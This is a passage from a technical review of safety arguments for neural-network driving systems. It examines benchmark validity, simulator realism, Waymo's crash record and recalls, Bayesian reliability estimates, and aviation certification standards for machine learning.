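| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 15 | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 24 | 1 |

The test on recorded data missed 150 of the 224 closed-loop failures. In one of the missed runs, the steering error was below 1 degree in every image, but the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre.

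Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that large errors on recorded data always led to violations in closed loop. The two exceptions in the table were close to both limits and occurred on short roads, where the car had little time to drift. But the finding is less informative than it seems, because the car strayed in 83% of all runs. It strayed in 97% of the runs where the network had failed on recorded data, but also in 77% of those where it had passed.

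The networks met this specification in 194 runs, but the car strayed from its lane centre in 150 of them, so the second premise of the component-level rule was false for that specification.

The specification was probably also too loose. Ul Haq and colleagues chose a limit of 2.5 degrees on the basis that an error of this size moves a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is true if the car travels in a straight line 2.5 degrees off the lane's direction. But if the front wheels point 2.5 degrees too far to one side, the car keeps turning. In the bicycle model used for the racing car, a car with 2.7 metres between its axles would be about 4 metres to the side after the same time. Ul Haq and colleagues report that a limit of 1.25 degrees changes the counts but still leaves many disagreements. No limit on the average size of the errors can distinguish steady errors from alternating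 ones.

The simulator could also have caused some of the failures. To check this, Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of the real drive that had similar steering angles. The average errors on real and simulated pictures differed by about 0.7 degrees for Autumn, 0.6 for Komanda and 2.0 for Chauffeur, which did worse on simulated pictures. This supports the observation model for pictures taken from the correct path in sunny weather, since the real recording had no other weather. But the 90 scenarios also included snow and rain, and in closed loop the networks saw the road from positions that the check did not cover.

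Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions under which developers could rely on recorded data and skip the simulator. They tested more than 700 scenarios in about 350 hours of simulation. Their best rule for predicting when recorded-data and simulator tests would agree was right 71% of the time. It applied only to Chauffeur on certain straight roads, and the other networks had different rules.

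### Predicting closed-loop scores from recordings

Later benchmarks for recorded data no longer just measure the distance to the human's path. NAVSIM, introduced in 2024, shows the network real recorded pictures and asks for a plan for the next four seconds. It then simulates the car following this plan while everyone else repeats their recorded movements, and calculates a score from five sub-scores:

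```
score = no collision × stays on road
        × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12
```

The collision sub-score counts only collisions for which the network's car is at fault. An at-fault collision or leaving the road can reduce the whole score to zero. The time-to-collision term reflects how close the plan comes to a crash, and the progress term measures how far the car gets.

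Bench2Drive, also from 2024, is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA, where other road users react to the tested vehicle. Its main metric, the driving score, is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a factor for each infraction.

Wang and colleagues collected published results for 15 systems, eight of which had complete scores on both benchmarks. They calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the systems in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

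| Measure on recorded data | Systems | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human's path | 7 | −0.36 |
| NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress | 8 | 0.83 |
| Stays on road | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 8 | 0.59 |
| No collision | 8 | 0.45 |

A smaller distance from the human's path is better, so a perfect predictor in the first row would have a correlation of −1. With only seven systems, −0.36 could easily be chance. UniAD, an end-to-end network from 2023, stayed closest to the human's path but had the second-lowest driving score of the seven.

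The NAVSIM score matches the Bench2Drive ranking much better, with only three of the 28 pairs of systems in a different order. DriveSuprim beats SparseDriveV2 on NAVSIM but loses to it on Bench2Drive, and SafeDrive likewise loses to two systems that it beat on NAVSIM.

SafeDrive has the best sub-scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. Wang and colleagues think it loses points in closed loop because it drives too cautiously and slowly. Their data does not fit this explanation well, because SafeDrive has the third-best progress of the eight and the version of the driving score they use leaves out penalties for slow driving.

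Surprisingly, the collision sub-score predicts the closed-loop result worst. One reason is that all eight systems score between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, so it barely separates them. Another is that the driving score depends heavily on how much of the route a car completes. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying only "stays on road" by "progress" predicts the order of the systems as well as the full NAVSIM score does. A developer could therefore predict driving scores well without looking at collisions, so the correlation of 0.90 does not show that recorded data predicts collisions.

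The figure is uncertain even as a prediction of driving scores. Wang and colleagues note that the same system's score can vary by about 5 points between runs. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three more systems with both scores. One of them, EvaDrive, has a NAVSIM score of 94.9, higher than any in the correlation study, but a driving score of only 64.96. Including these three systems lowers the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.63. The developers may have tested different versions of a system on the two benchmarks, which could explain some of the drop.

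Recorded data is probably more useful for comparing versions of one network than for comparing networks of different designs. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Waymo, a robotaxi company, added data and computing power to networks of a single design. The error on recorded data and the closed-loop failure rate fell together along a regular curve, but this relationship does not hold across different designs.

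### What the closed-loop score rewards

A holistic argument needs a specification for the system, though not for the network. A benchmark's routes, measures and limits provide one. Bench2Drive multiplies the driving score by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes its route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, while one that stops safely after 40% of the route and stays there scores 40. That may be acceptable for ranking research systems, but in an assurance case the car that stops safely should score higher. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, which counts only routes completed without an infraction.

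*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that another of Bench2Drive's measures, comfort, mostly rewards standing still. The benchmark divides each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if acceleration, turning and similar quantities stay within limits taken from human driving. The code has several mistakes. It assumes 10 measurements a second when the simulator records 20, which doubles some of the values. It also compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which makes the rates look 57 times too large. A moving car therefore fails nearly every segment, while a stationary car passes them all.

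Across eight systems, the correlation between comfort and time spent standing still was 0.97. UniAD and VAD, another end-to-end network from 2023, stood still for almost half the time and had the best comfort scores but the worst driving scores. The comfort measure was therefore misleading, because it made good driving look necessarily uncomfortable.

Correcting the mistakes in the program lowered the correlation only to 0.66, because a stationary car is still credited with a comfortable segment every second. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues divided the route into equal distances instead of seconds, the correlation fell to 0.06. They point out that this change removes the advantage of standing still by design, so the low correlation does not prove that the new measure captures comfort.

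The network does not always steer, which is a more serious problem for the holistic argument. UniAD and VAD return a planned path, and Bench2Drive's standard controller turns it into steering commands. The controller also receives a target point on the route. It steers towards this point instead of following the network's path if doing so requires a smaller steering angle or if the car is far off course. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. This can hide the network's drift, and it can also cancel a swerve that the network planned around an obstacle.

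Aghajanzadeh and colleagues removed this behaviour and repeated the test on ten routes. They also tested a program that uses no sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the target point.

| Driver | Driving score | Routes completed without infraction |
|---|---|---|
| No sensors, constant speed | 48.57 | 2 of 10 |
| UniAD, standard controller | 53.42 | 3 of 10 |
| UniAD, always steering itself | 19.76 | 0 of 10 |
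| VAD, standard controller | 52.37 | 3 of 10 |
| VAD, always steering itself | 52.49 | 3 of 10 |

With the standard controller, both networks scored less than 5 points more than a driver that cannot see. Without that controller, UniAD's score collapsed, while VAD's hardly changed. A whole-system result applies only to the exact combination tested. A maker selling UniAD with the standard controller could therefore use the standard score, but it is little evidence of how UniAD would perform with any other controller.

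The benchmark also gave the networks inputs unlike those in their training data. Each receives either the target point or a driving command derived from it, such as "turn left". This point was typically about 5 metres ahead of the car in the training data, but in the benchmark it was typically 65 metres ahead for UniAD and 17 for VAD. Moving it closer raised UniAD's score from 19.76 to 26.06 and VAD's from 52.49 to 59.32. An interface specification giving the expected distance would have revealed the mismatch before any simulation.

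Ten routes is a small sample, and the effect on UniAD looks smaller on the full benchmark of 220 routes. With both corrections, UniAD scores 37.58 on the full benchmark and VAD scores 46.18. The published scores collected by Wang and colleagues are 45.81 for UniAD and 42.35 for VAD, so the corrections seem to reverse the order of the two networks. The corrections barely affect the correlation with NAVSIM, because UniAD has the lowest driving score of the eight systems in that study with or without them. But Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined only one of the other seven systems, SparseDriveV2, so similar faults may affect the remaining six.

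### How realistic the simulation is

Even a perfect score applies only to the simulated world. The model-validity claim for a driving simulator covers the images, the car's motion, the behaviour of other road users, and the mix of situations. No current benchmark is realistic in all four respects.

| Test | Pictures | Network's decisions change the next picture | Other road users react |
|---|---|---|---|
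| Comparison with a human's recorded path | Real | No | No |
| NAVSIM, first version | Real | No | No |
| DriveE2E | Simulated copies of real junctions | Yes | No |
| Bench2Drive | Simulated | Yes | Yes |

The second version of NAVSIM falls between the first version and a closed-loop test. According to Yang and colleagues, it adds a second stage with artificial images that depend on what the network did in the first stage. It can therefore test whether a network recovers from a small deviation, but only once.

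Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DriveE2E* that the traffic in benchmarks such as Bench2Drive may not resemble real traffic because people invented it. They rebuilt 15 Beijing junctions in the CARLA simulator and recreated 800 scenes from more than 100 hours of roadside video. The network controls its own car freely, while all other road users follow their recorded paths without reacting to it. The team chose to replay recordings because existing models of reacting drivers can behave erratically at busy junctions and simulating so many drivers would take too long.

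Recorded traffic is realistic as long as the network does what the original driver did, and becomes less realistic the further the two diverge. Simulated drivers respond to the network, but their responses may be wrong from the start. Neither problem matters much for a claim about lane keeping on an empty road, where the camera images and the steering model deserve the most attention. A claim about merging into traffic depends mainly on how other drivers react, so recorded traffic could make a safe network look dangerous or a dangerous one look safe. Tests on public roads avoid all of these problems, but observing rare events takes a great deal of driving.

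### Few places for a component specification

Since both kinds of test have such gaps, a developer might want to combine them in a component-level argument. In principle, this is possible for lane keeping, with the correction described earlier (1 degree per second for each metre, and 1.2 for each degree of heading) as the specification. If the network's turning rate is always within 0.1 degrees per second of this rule, a car that starts on the centre line never drifts more than 10 centimetres from it, whatever the pattern of errors. Unlike a limit on the average error, this specification covers how the network should respond when the car is off centre. Testing it requires pictures from off-centre positions. Ordinary recordings lack these, so developers would have to collect or generate them.

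In traffic, nobody can write such a rule for turning pictures into steering angles, because the right angle depends on everything in view. SMIRK's developers could set targets for a detector because it output the pedestrians' locations. A network that turns pictures directly into steering angles has no such intermediate output for developers to specify.

Many networks that developers call end-to-end produce intermediate results. Guan and colleagues describe how UniAD detects and tracks objects, maps the road and predicts movements before it plans a path. An engineer could require, for instance, that the network detect every pedestrian within 50 metres. But a correct detection protects the pedestrian only if the planning part of the network uses it. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues noticed that UniAD perceives and predicts well but its planning part makes little use of the results. The network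 could therefore meet the detection requirement in full while the car drove into someone it had detected.

With a separate detector, the planner receives only the reported objects, so engineers can analyse the planner for every report that the specification allows. The parts of an end-to-end network also exchange large sets of learned numbers with no fixed meaning. An analysis of the planning part would have to cover those numbers too, and nobody knows how to specify them. Guan and colleagues add that some intermediate results exist only for training and are unavailable when the car drives, so a run-time monitor cannot check them.

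The network's output is the most usable remaining interface, especially if it is a planned path rather than a steering angle. Software can check whether a path stays on the road and keeps clear of known objects, whereas the effect of a single steering angle depends on the car's speed and on what follows. If a run-time monitor blocked every unsafe path and could always stop the car safely instead, the safety argument would depend on the monitor rather than the planning network. The monitor would need the locations of other road users, and if it used a neural network to find them, the developer would again need a specification for a detector.

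## Robotaxi fleets: evidence from miles driven

A company whose cars already carry passengers can count real crashes instead of simulating them. The count reflects everything that affects safety, including the networks, the brakes, the maps, the remote staff and other drivers. Counting crashes doesn't require a specification for a network or a model of a camera. A long enough operating record is therefore the most direct evidence for a whole-system argument.

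### How many miles are enough

Suppose that failures of some kind happen at random, at a constant average rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is then e^(−rn). A failure-free record supports the claim that the true rate is below r if a car with rate r would very probably have failed by now. For confidence C in the claim, the number of miles is:

```
e^(−rn) = 1 − C
n = −ln(1 − C) / r
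```

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so showing that a failure rate is below r takes about 3/r miles or hours without a failure. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Showing that a robotaxi's rate is below one death per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a death. A common target in aviation is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing that by experience takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or a thousand aircraft flying continuously for more than 340 years.

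The required distance rises from 300 million miles to 474 million if one death occurs, and to 630 million if two occur. Stronger claims also require more miles, and a maker who wants to show a rate of 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles needs 1.5 billion miles without a death.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli made this point about safety-critical software, as did Littlewood and Strigini. RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied it to cars and calculated a figure of 275 million miles from a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

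Minor crashes are far more frequent than fatal ones, so a fleet can measure their rate much sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board. That was enough to detect moderate to large differences in how often low-severity events occur. But a low rate of minor crashes is evidence about deaths only if the two have similar causes.

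### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts and intervals below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences, treating the human rate as exactly known.

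| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The human figures come from police reports and local mileage data. Waymo restricts them to passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix.

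Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in a crash after 100. A robotaxi that collides with someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as bad compared with one crash per 200 miles. The national human rate is 1.9 per million miles counting crashes and 3.3 counting crashed vehicles.

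The reduction differs greatly between types of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes the figures are 169 and 88. In most of those 88, another driver probably hit the Waymo car from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analyzed federal crash reports from all operators and found that, in the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit automated cars about eight times as often as automated cars hit other vehicles.

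### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison of robotaxi and human crash rates for 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies must report even slight contact, so the researchers counted only crashes that they thought a human driver would have reported to the police. They judged that 22% of 736 crashes of automated vehicles met this standard (Carrier Management, 2026). Waymo was the only company with usable mileage data. Its driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

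The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's own figure for injury crashes is 90%. The two studies count different things, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the 35% figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. But Collision Repair Mag notes that the study covered only about 555,000 Waymo miles there, over which a driver with the study's average human rate would have about two crashes.

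Two features of the injury figures favour Waymo. The company raises the human benchmark to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Robotaxis also often drive with nobody inside who could be injured. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car without passengers. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 44% of those involving an occupied automated car and 14% of those involving an empty one. If crashes with empty cars had injured people as often as crashes with occupied ones, there would have been about 1.56 times as many injury crashes, and the reduction would fall to 72%. With both adjustments, the reduction would be about 59%.

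Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. The empty cars therefore probably explain only part of the difference.

The data also depend on how operators describe their own crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points show that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but a language model given only the descriptions identified this in 7 of them. This bias matters most for studies that judge crashes from the text, such as the IIHS study.

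The comparison with average drivers sets a low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Insurance claims allow a slightly stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises one covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which bodily-injury claims were 92% below those for all human drivers and 90% below those for drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance.

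### What the record can support

The evidence is strong that Waymo's fleet has had far fewer injury and airbag crashes than average human drivers on ordinary streets in these cities, and none of the objections comes close to cancelling the difference.

The claim about serious injuries is also well supported for the fleet as a whole, but it rests on three crashes. Waymo needs a police report to classify a serious injury and marks the crash as "unknown" if it cannot get one in time. Three more serious crashes would double the count, although the reduction would still be about 90%. The evidence for single cities is weaker. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta, but human drivers would average only about two serious crashes over the same distance there and would have none about 15% of the time.

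The record cannot yet support a claim about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had three or four fatal accidents in 271.3 million miles. Even if the fleet had none, that mileage would show with 95% confidence only that its fatal accident rate is below 1.1 per 100 million miles. Waymo says that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result and does not report deaths separately. Its previous update, Waymo (2026), covered just over 220 million miles to the end of March, so the fleet now adds about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would take another six years to reach the 1.5 billion miles needed to show a rate below 0.2 per 100 million miles, even with no fatal accidents.

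### What an average can hide

The formula assumes that r stays the same. But Waymo's total combines several years of software releases, and only the latest one is on the road. Waymo points out that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown, and that dividing the data by release would leave too little in each part. Both points are true, but the second means that the record is weak evidence about any particular release. In October 2025 the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week. At that rate, a release would accumulate about 16 million miles in eight weeks. Even with no deaths, the formula would show only that the release's death rate was below about 19 per 100 million miles, a limit more than ten times the human rate.

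Pooling miles from different software releases is reasonable if each release is at least as safe as the one before. That depends on how the company develops and tests its software, and the mileage does not prove it.

New cities change the mix of situations. Suppose a crash is 100 times as likely as usual on a flooded road. If floods affect one mile in 10,000, they add only 1% to the overall crash rate, and nobody would notice. In a city where floods affect one mile in 100, the same weakness doubles the rate.

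Waymo had a weakness of this kind. During severe weather in San Antonio, which is not among the five cities in Waymo's crash data, one of its cars entered an impassable flooded road. The company then recalled 3,791 cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), says that on faster roads the cars might slow down for impassable water but not stop. Waymo tightened its weather limits to narrow the cars' operating conditions until the software is better.

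Traffic also changes. Other drivers may learn to cut in front of robotaxis that always brake, and human-driven cars may become safer as more of them get automatic braking. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven only a limited number of miles.

### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In late 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for these buses but then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the cause.

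1. The software already had a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses.
2. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed the way the software predicts what other road users intend to do. It reached most of the fleet in mid-September.
3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
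4. The old feature then made it drive on, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The feature had caused no such trouble before the predictions changed. The new prediction method may well have scored better when the engineers tested it separately. The second premise of the component-level rule failed because the rest of the software was not safe with every predictor its developers would have accepted.

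NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta that had driven around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The first known case occurred on 22 September, but in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency reasoned that earlier cases were likely because Waymo's cars were driving so many miles. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 cars in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

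The fault caused no collisions, so it did not appear in the crash statistics. People found it by checking one specific rule of behaviour, in some cases with cameras mounted on the buses. The failure rate should also have been measured per encounter with a stopped school bus rather than per mile. By the same formula, 3,000 encounters without a violation would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, no matter how many miles the cars had driven elsewhere.

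The correction made the cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. This is a sensible repair because stopping no longer depends on a prediction. In December, Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that the company also declined to suspend service near schools.

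The operating record could not yet have supported that statement. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. To show with 95% confidence that a correction has cut this rate by 90%, a fleet of the same size needs about 18 school weeks without a citation, and Waymo had had about three. A letter from Austin's school district, in NHTSA's files, was also evidence against the statement. It reported 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the updates.

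A later case was caused by a remote assistant's mistake. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. No specification for a network would have covered the assistant's mistake, but a whole-system safety argument has to include the remote staff.

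In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Excluding the summer holidays, that period is still roughly the 18 weeks required. But not every violation leads to a citation, and the first known violation did not lead to one.

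### What Waymo's safety case adds

Waymo bases its claim that its cars are safe enough on a safety case, not on the crash comparison. The top-level goal of the safety case is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Before releasing new software, the company divides the possible hazards into categories, sets acceptance criteria and checks the evidence against them. After release, it uses the crash record to test whether this process works.

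The evidence covers three layers: the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour, and operations. Component evidence, such as tests of sensors and brakes, belongs mostly in the first layer. For driving behaviour, Waymo compares its software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a modelled driver who is unimpaired and watching the conflict. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The evidence on operations includes an outside audit of the remote-assistance programme.

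The simulated crashes provide evidence about the outcome that is too rare to measure from the miles driven, but relying on them requires the claim that the simulation model is valid, which is not needed when using the operating record. They also show only how the software handles crashes that humans caused. A human driver is unlikely to pass a school bus to get out of its way, so old crash reports would not have revealed that fault.

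Waymo's public summary of its safety case gives no acceptance criteria and no specification for any network, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the argument is component-level. The summary states that good results on the road build confidence that the same process will work for later expansions. That process also produced the August 2025 release. The fault in that release shows that a system can have a new, systematic error even when its crash record is good and the release was approved, although one fault without a collision does not discredit the process.

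### Using verification to reduce the miles

Engineers who have proofs or test results for a network before it goes on the road should not have to rely on operating experience alone. *Bayesian inference* combines the two kinds of evidence. It starts from a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with operating experience. But nobody can justify a complete prior, and choosing one for convenience may make the result too optimistic.

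*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) uses *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only part of a prior, for example "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most ε". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with this statement gives the least favourable conclusion.

For a failure-free record we can work out the worst case by hand. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let r be the higher rate that we want to rule out. The least favourable prior puts all of θ at exactly ε, the worst value allowed. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above r, where a dangerous system is hardest to tell from a safe one. For a final confidence of C, the number of failure-free miles is:

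```
n = [ ln(C / (1 − C)) − ln(θ / (1 − θ)) ] / (r − ε)
```

The table uses r = 1 death per 100 million miles, ε = 1 per billion and C = 95%.

| Confidence before driving (θ) | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327 million |
| 80% | 173 million |
| 90% | 83 million |
| 94% | 21 million |

At 90%, the earlier evidence replaces almost three quarters of the 300 million miles. At 50%, the method requires more miles than the simple formula does. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief about this system, while the ordinary 95% is how often the procedure gives a correct bound.

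The argument now depends on where ε and θ come from, which Zhao and colleagues illustrate with a one-input network. A solver proves that the network's answer does not change within a small interval around each training example. If these intervals cover 99.9% of the possible inputs, and all inputs are equally likely, the network can be wrong on at most 0.1% of them, so ε is 0.001. The assessor's doubt, 1 − θ, covers the possibility that the solver has a bug or that the correct answer changes within an interval.

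This does not carry over to cameras. A picture has 1.8 million colour values, so a region that covered 99.9% of the range of each value would still contain practically none of the possible pictures. As in the taxiing example, nobody can describe which of the possible pictures a real camera would produce.

The ε from such a proof is also an error rate per picture, while the claim about the car concerns deaths per mile. At 20 m/s and ten pictures a second, a camera takes about 800 pictures a mile. If every error were fatal, a rate of one death per 100 million miles would allow only one error in about 80 billion pictures. Most errors are harmless, so the requirement is much weaker, but calculating it requires knowing how network errors lead to collisions, as in any other component-level argument. Zhao and colleagues say that the network's required reliability should be derived from the system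 around it. They consider how to do this an open problem when a backup may fail on the same difficult inputs.

The method also assumes that the system does not change, that the mix of situations stays constant, and that failures on successive demands are independent. Zhao and colleagues believe that the last assumption does little harm when failures are very rare, but they want further study. They point to extensions that address the other two by allowing for a replaced system or a different mix of situations.

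An assessor could treat a software update in this way, using the previous release's record to choose ε. Suppose the previous release had a demonstrated rate of one death per billion miles, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The new release must then drive 83 million miles without a death. At 50 million miles a quarter, that takes about five months, but the correction to the faulty school-bus release came only 11 weeks after that release.

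## Certification rules for aircraft and road vehicles

Waymo designed its own safety case, but an aircraft maker has less choice because it needs approval from an aviation authority, which expects a component-level argument. This method predates the use of neural networks in aircraft.

### From the aircraft down to the line of code

Two documents describe the method. ARP4754, from the engineering society SAE International, covers the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C covers software.

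1. They ask what would happen if each function failed, and give it a level according to the worst effect: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for none. A catastrophic failure has to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours.
2. They draw fault trees, which show what combinations of small failures could cause a large one, and use them to decide how reliable each part has to be.
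3. They refine the system's requirements until every *item*, a single piece of software or hardware, has a correct and complete specification.
4. Programmers write the software and link each part of the code to the requirement that it implements. Testers check the software against every requirement.
5. Engineers put the items together and test the result at each level, up to the whole aircraft.

For a taxiing aircraft, the top requirement might be to stay within 8 metres of the centre line. One level down, the position system might have to report the aircraft's distance from the line with an error of at most a metre. Below that, each software routine would have its own requirement. ARP4754 thus supports the second premise of the component-level rule, that the system is safe with any item that meets its specification. DO-178C supports the first premise, that the item meets its specification.

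DO-178C also requires developers to look for unintended behaviour. They run all the requirement-based tests and record which parts of the code run, because a part that never runs may do something that no requirement mentions. This check is useless for a neural network, since every input passes through the same additions and multiplications. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100% coverage. That test would reveal nothing about a fault like the one in the first section, where the network gave a wrong output only for inputs between 0.40 and 0.41.

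### Two objections to specifying a network

Clavière and colleagues, two of whom worked for the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, think this method cannot work for neural networks. Their first objection is to step 3. Developers usually cannot refine the system's requirements into a correct and complete specification for a network, because they have only a set of examples. Each example gives the right output for one input, so the set does not specify the right outputs for inputs that fall between the examples.

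The second objection would apply even if the specification were complete. Training does not guarantee that the network conforms to its specification, so proving that it behaves exactly as specified may be impossible. Clavière and colleagues therefore propose skipping the item level and proving only that the overall system is safe, as they tried to do for ACAS Xu.

The first objection sets a stricter standard than a safety argument needs. DO-178C requires a complete specification partly to exclude all unintended behaviour, whereas the component-level rule requires only a specification strong enough to exclude danger. One inequality was enough for the car in a crosswind. But the objection holds for networks that take images as input, as it did for TaxiNet even after researchers had derived its permitted estimates from the system.

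The second objection also applies to conventional software, but less strongly, because programmers can usually find the faulty line and correct it. A developer who retrains a network to remove one error may introduce another somewhere else, so some errors will probably remain. The specification then has to permit these errors, and somebody has to show that the system tolerates them.

Proving safety remains difficult when the argument is made for the whole system instead of for each item. Clavière and colleagues did not prove safety for nearly a tenth of the starting states, and a certifier would still need an argument for those.

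### What the new aviation texts ask of a network

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, writes that it may be hard to describe a trained system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* is a gap analysis of why developers cannot reliably use the existing standards for AI. But neither body has concluded that the network should have no requirements of its own.

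SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983 / ED-324. It adds a layer between the system and the item, called the *machine learning constituent*. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation of the draft, describes the constituent as one or more trained models with the data processing they need, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". The system's developers set requirements for the constituent, and the constituent's developers show that it meets them. The existing standards for systems, software and hardware continue to apply above and below it.

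Under EASA's definition of *learning assurance*, quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers find and correct errors in the learning process until they can be confident that the network meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance", generalises well enough and is robust. This is the first premise of the component-level rule, except that it requires a level of performance instead of exact conformity.

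The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has not written detailed rules. Its 2024 roadmap sets out principles, such as starting with low-risk functions and with networks that stop learning before they enter service. In meetings with industry, it has also listed characteristics of a trained model that developers should base their requirements on. The table compares these characteristics with EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them.

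| Subject | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Test data that reflect the conditions of use | Defined behaviour inside the conditions, and an account of behaviour outside them |
| Data | Complete, correctly labelled and representative | Examples covering the whole range of valid inputs |
| Learning process | Records from the raw data to the installed model; proof that conversion for the aircraft's computer does no harm | No separate characteristic |
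| Generalisation | A numerical bound on how much worse the model may do on new inputs | Expected error, with a level of confidence |
| Robustness | Tests with small disturbances and abnormal situations | How much the output changes when the input changes |

The empty entry in the FAA's column reflects a disagreement over the draft standard. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker shows why both kinds of evidence are useful, because a check of the training data could have predicted it and tests after training measured it.

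### How far a generalisation bound reaches

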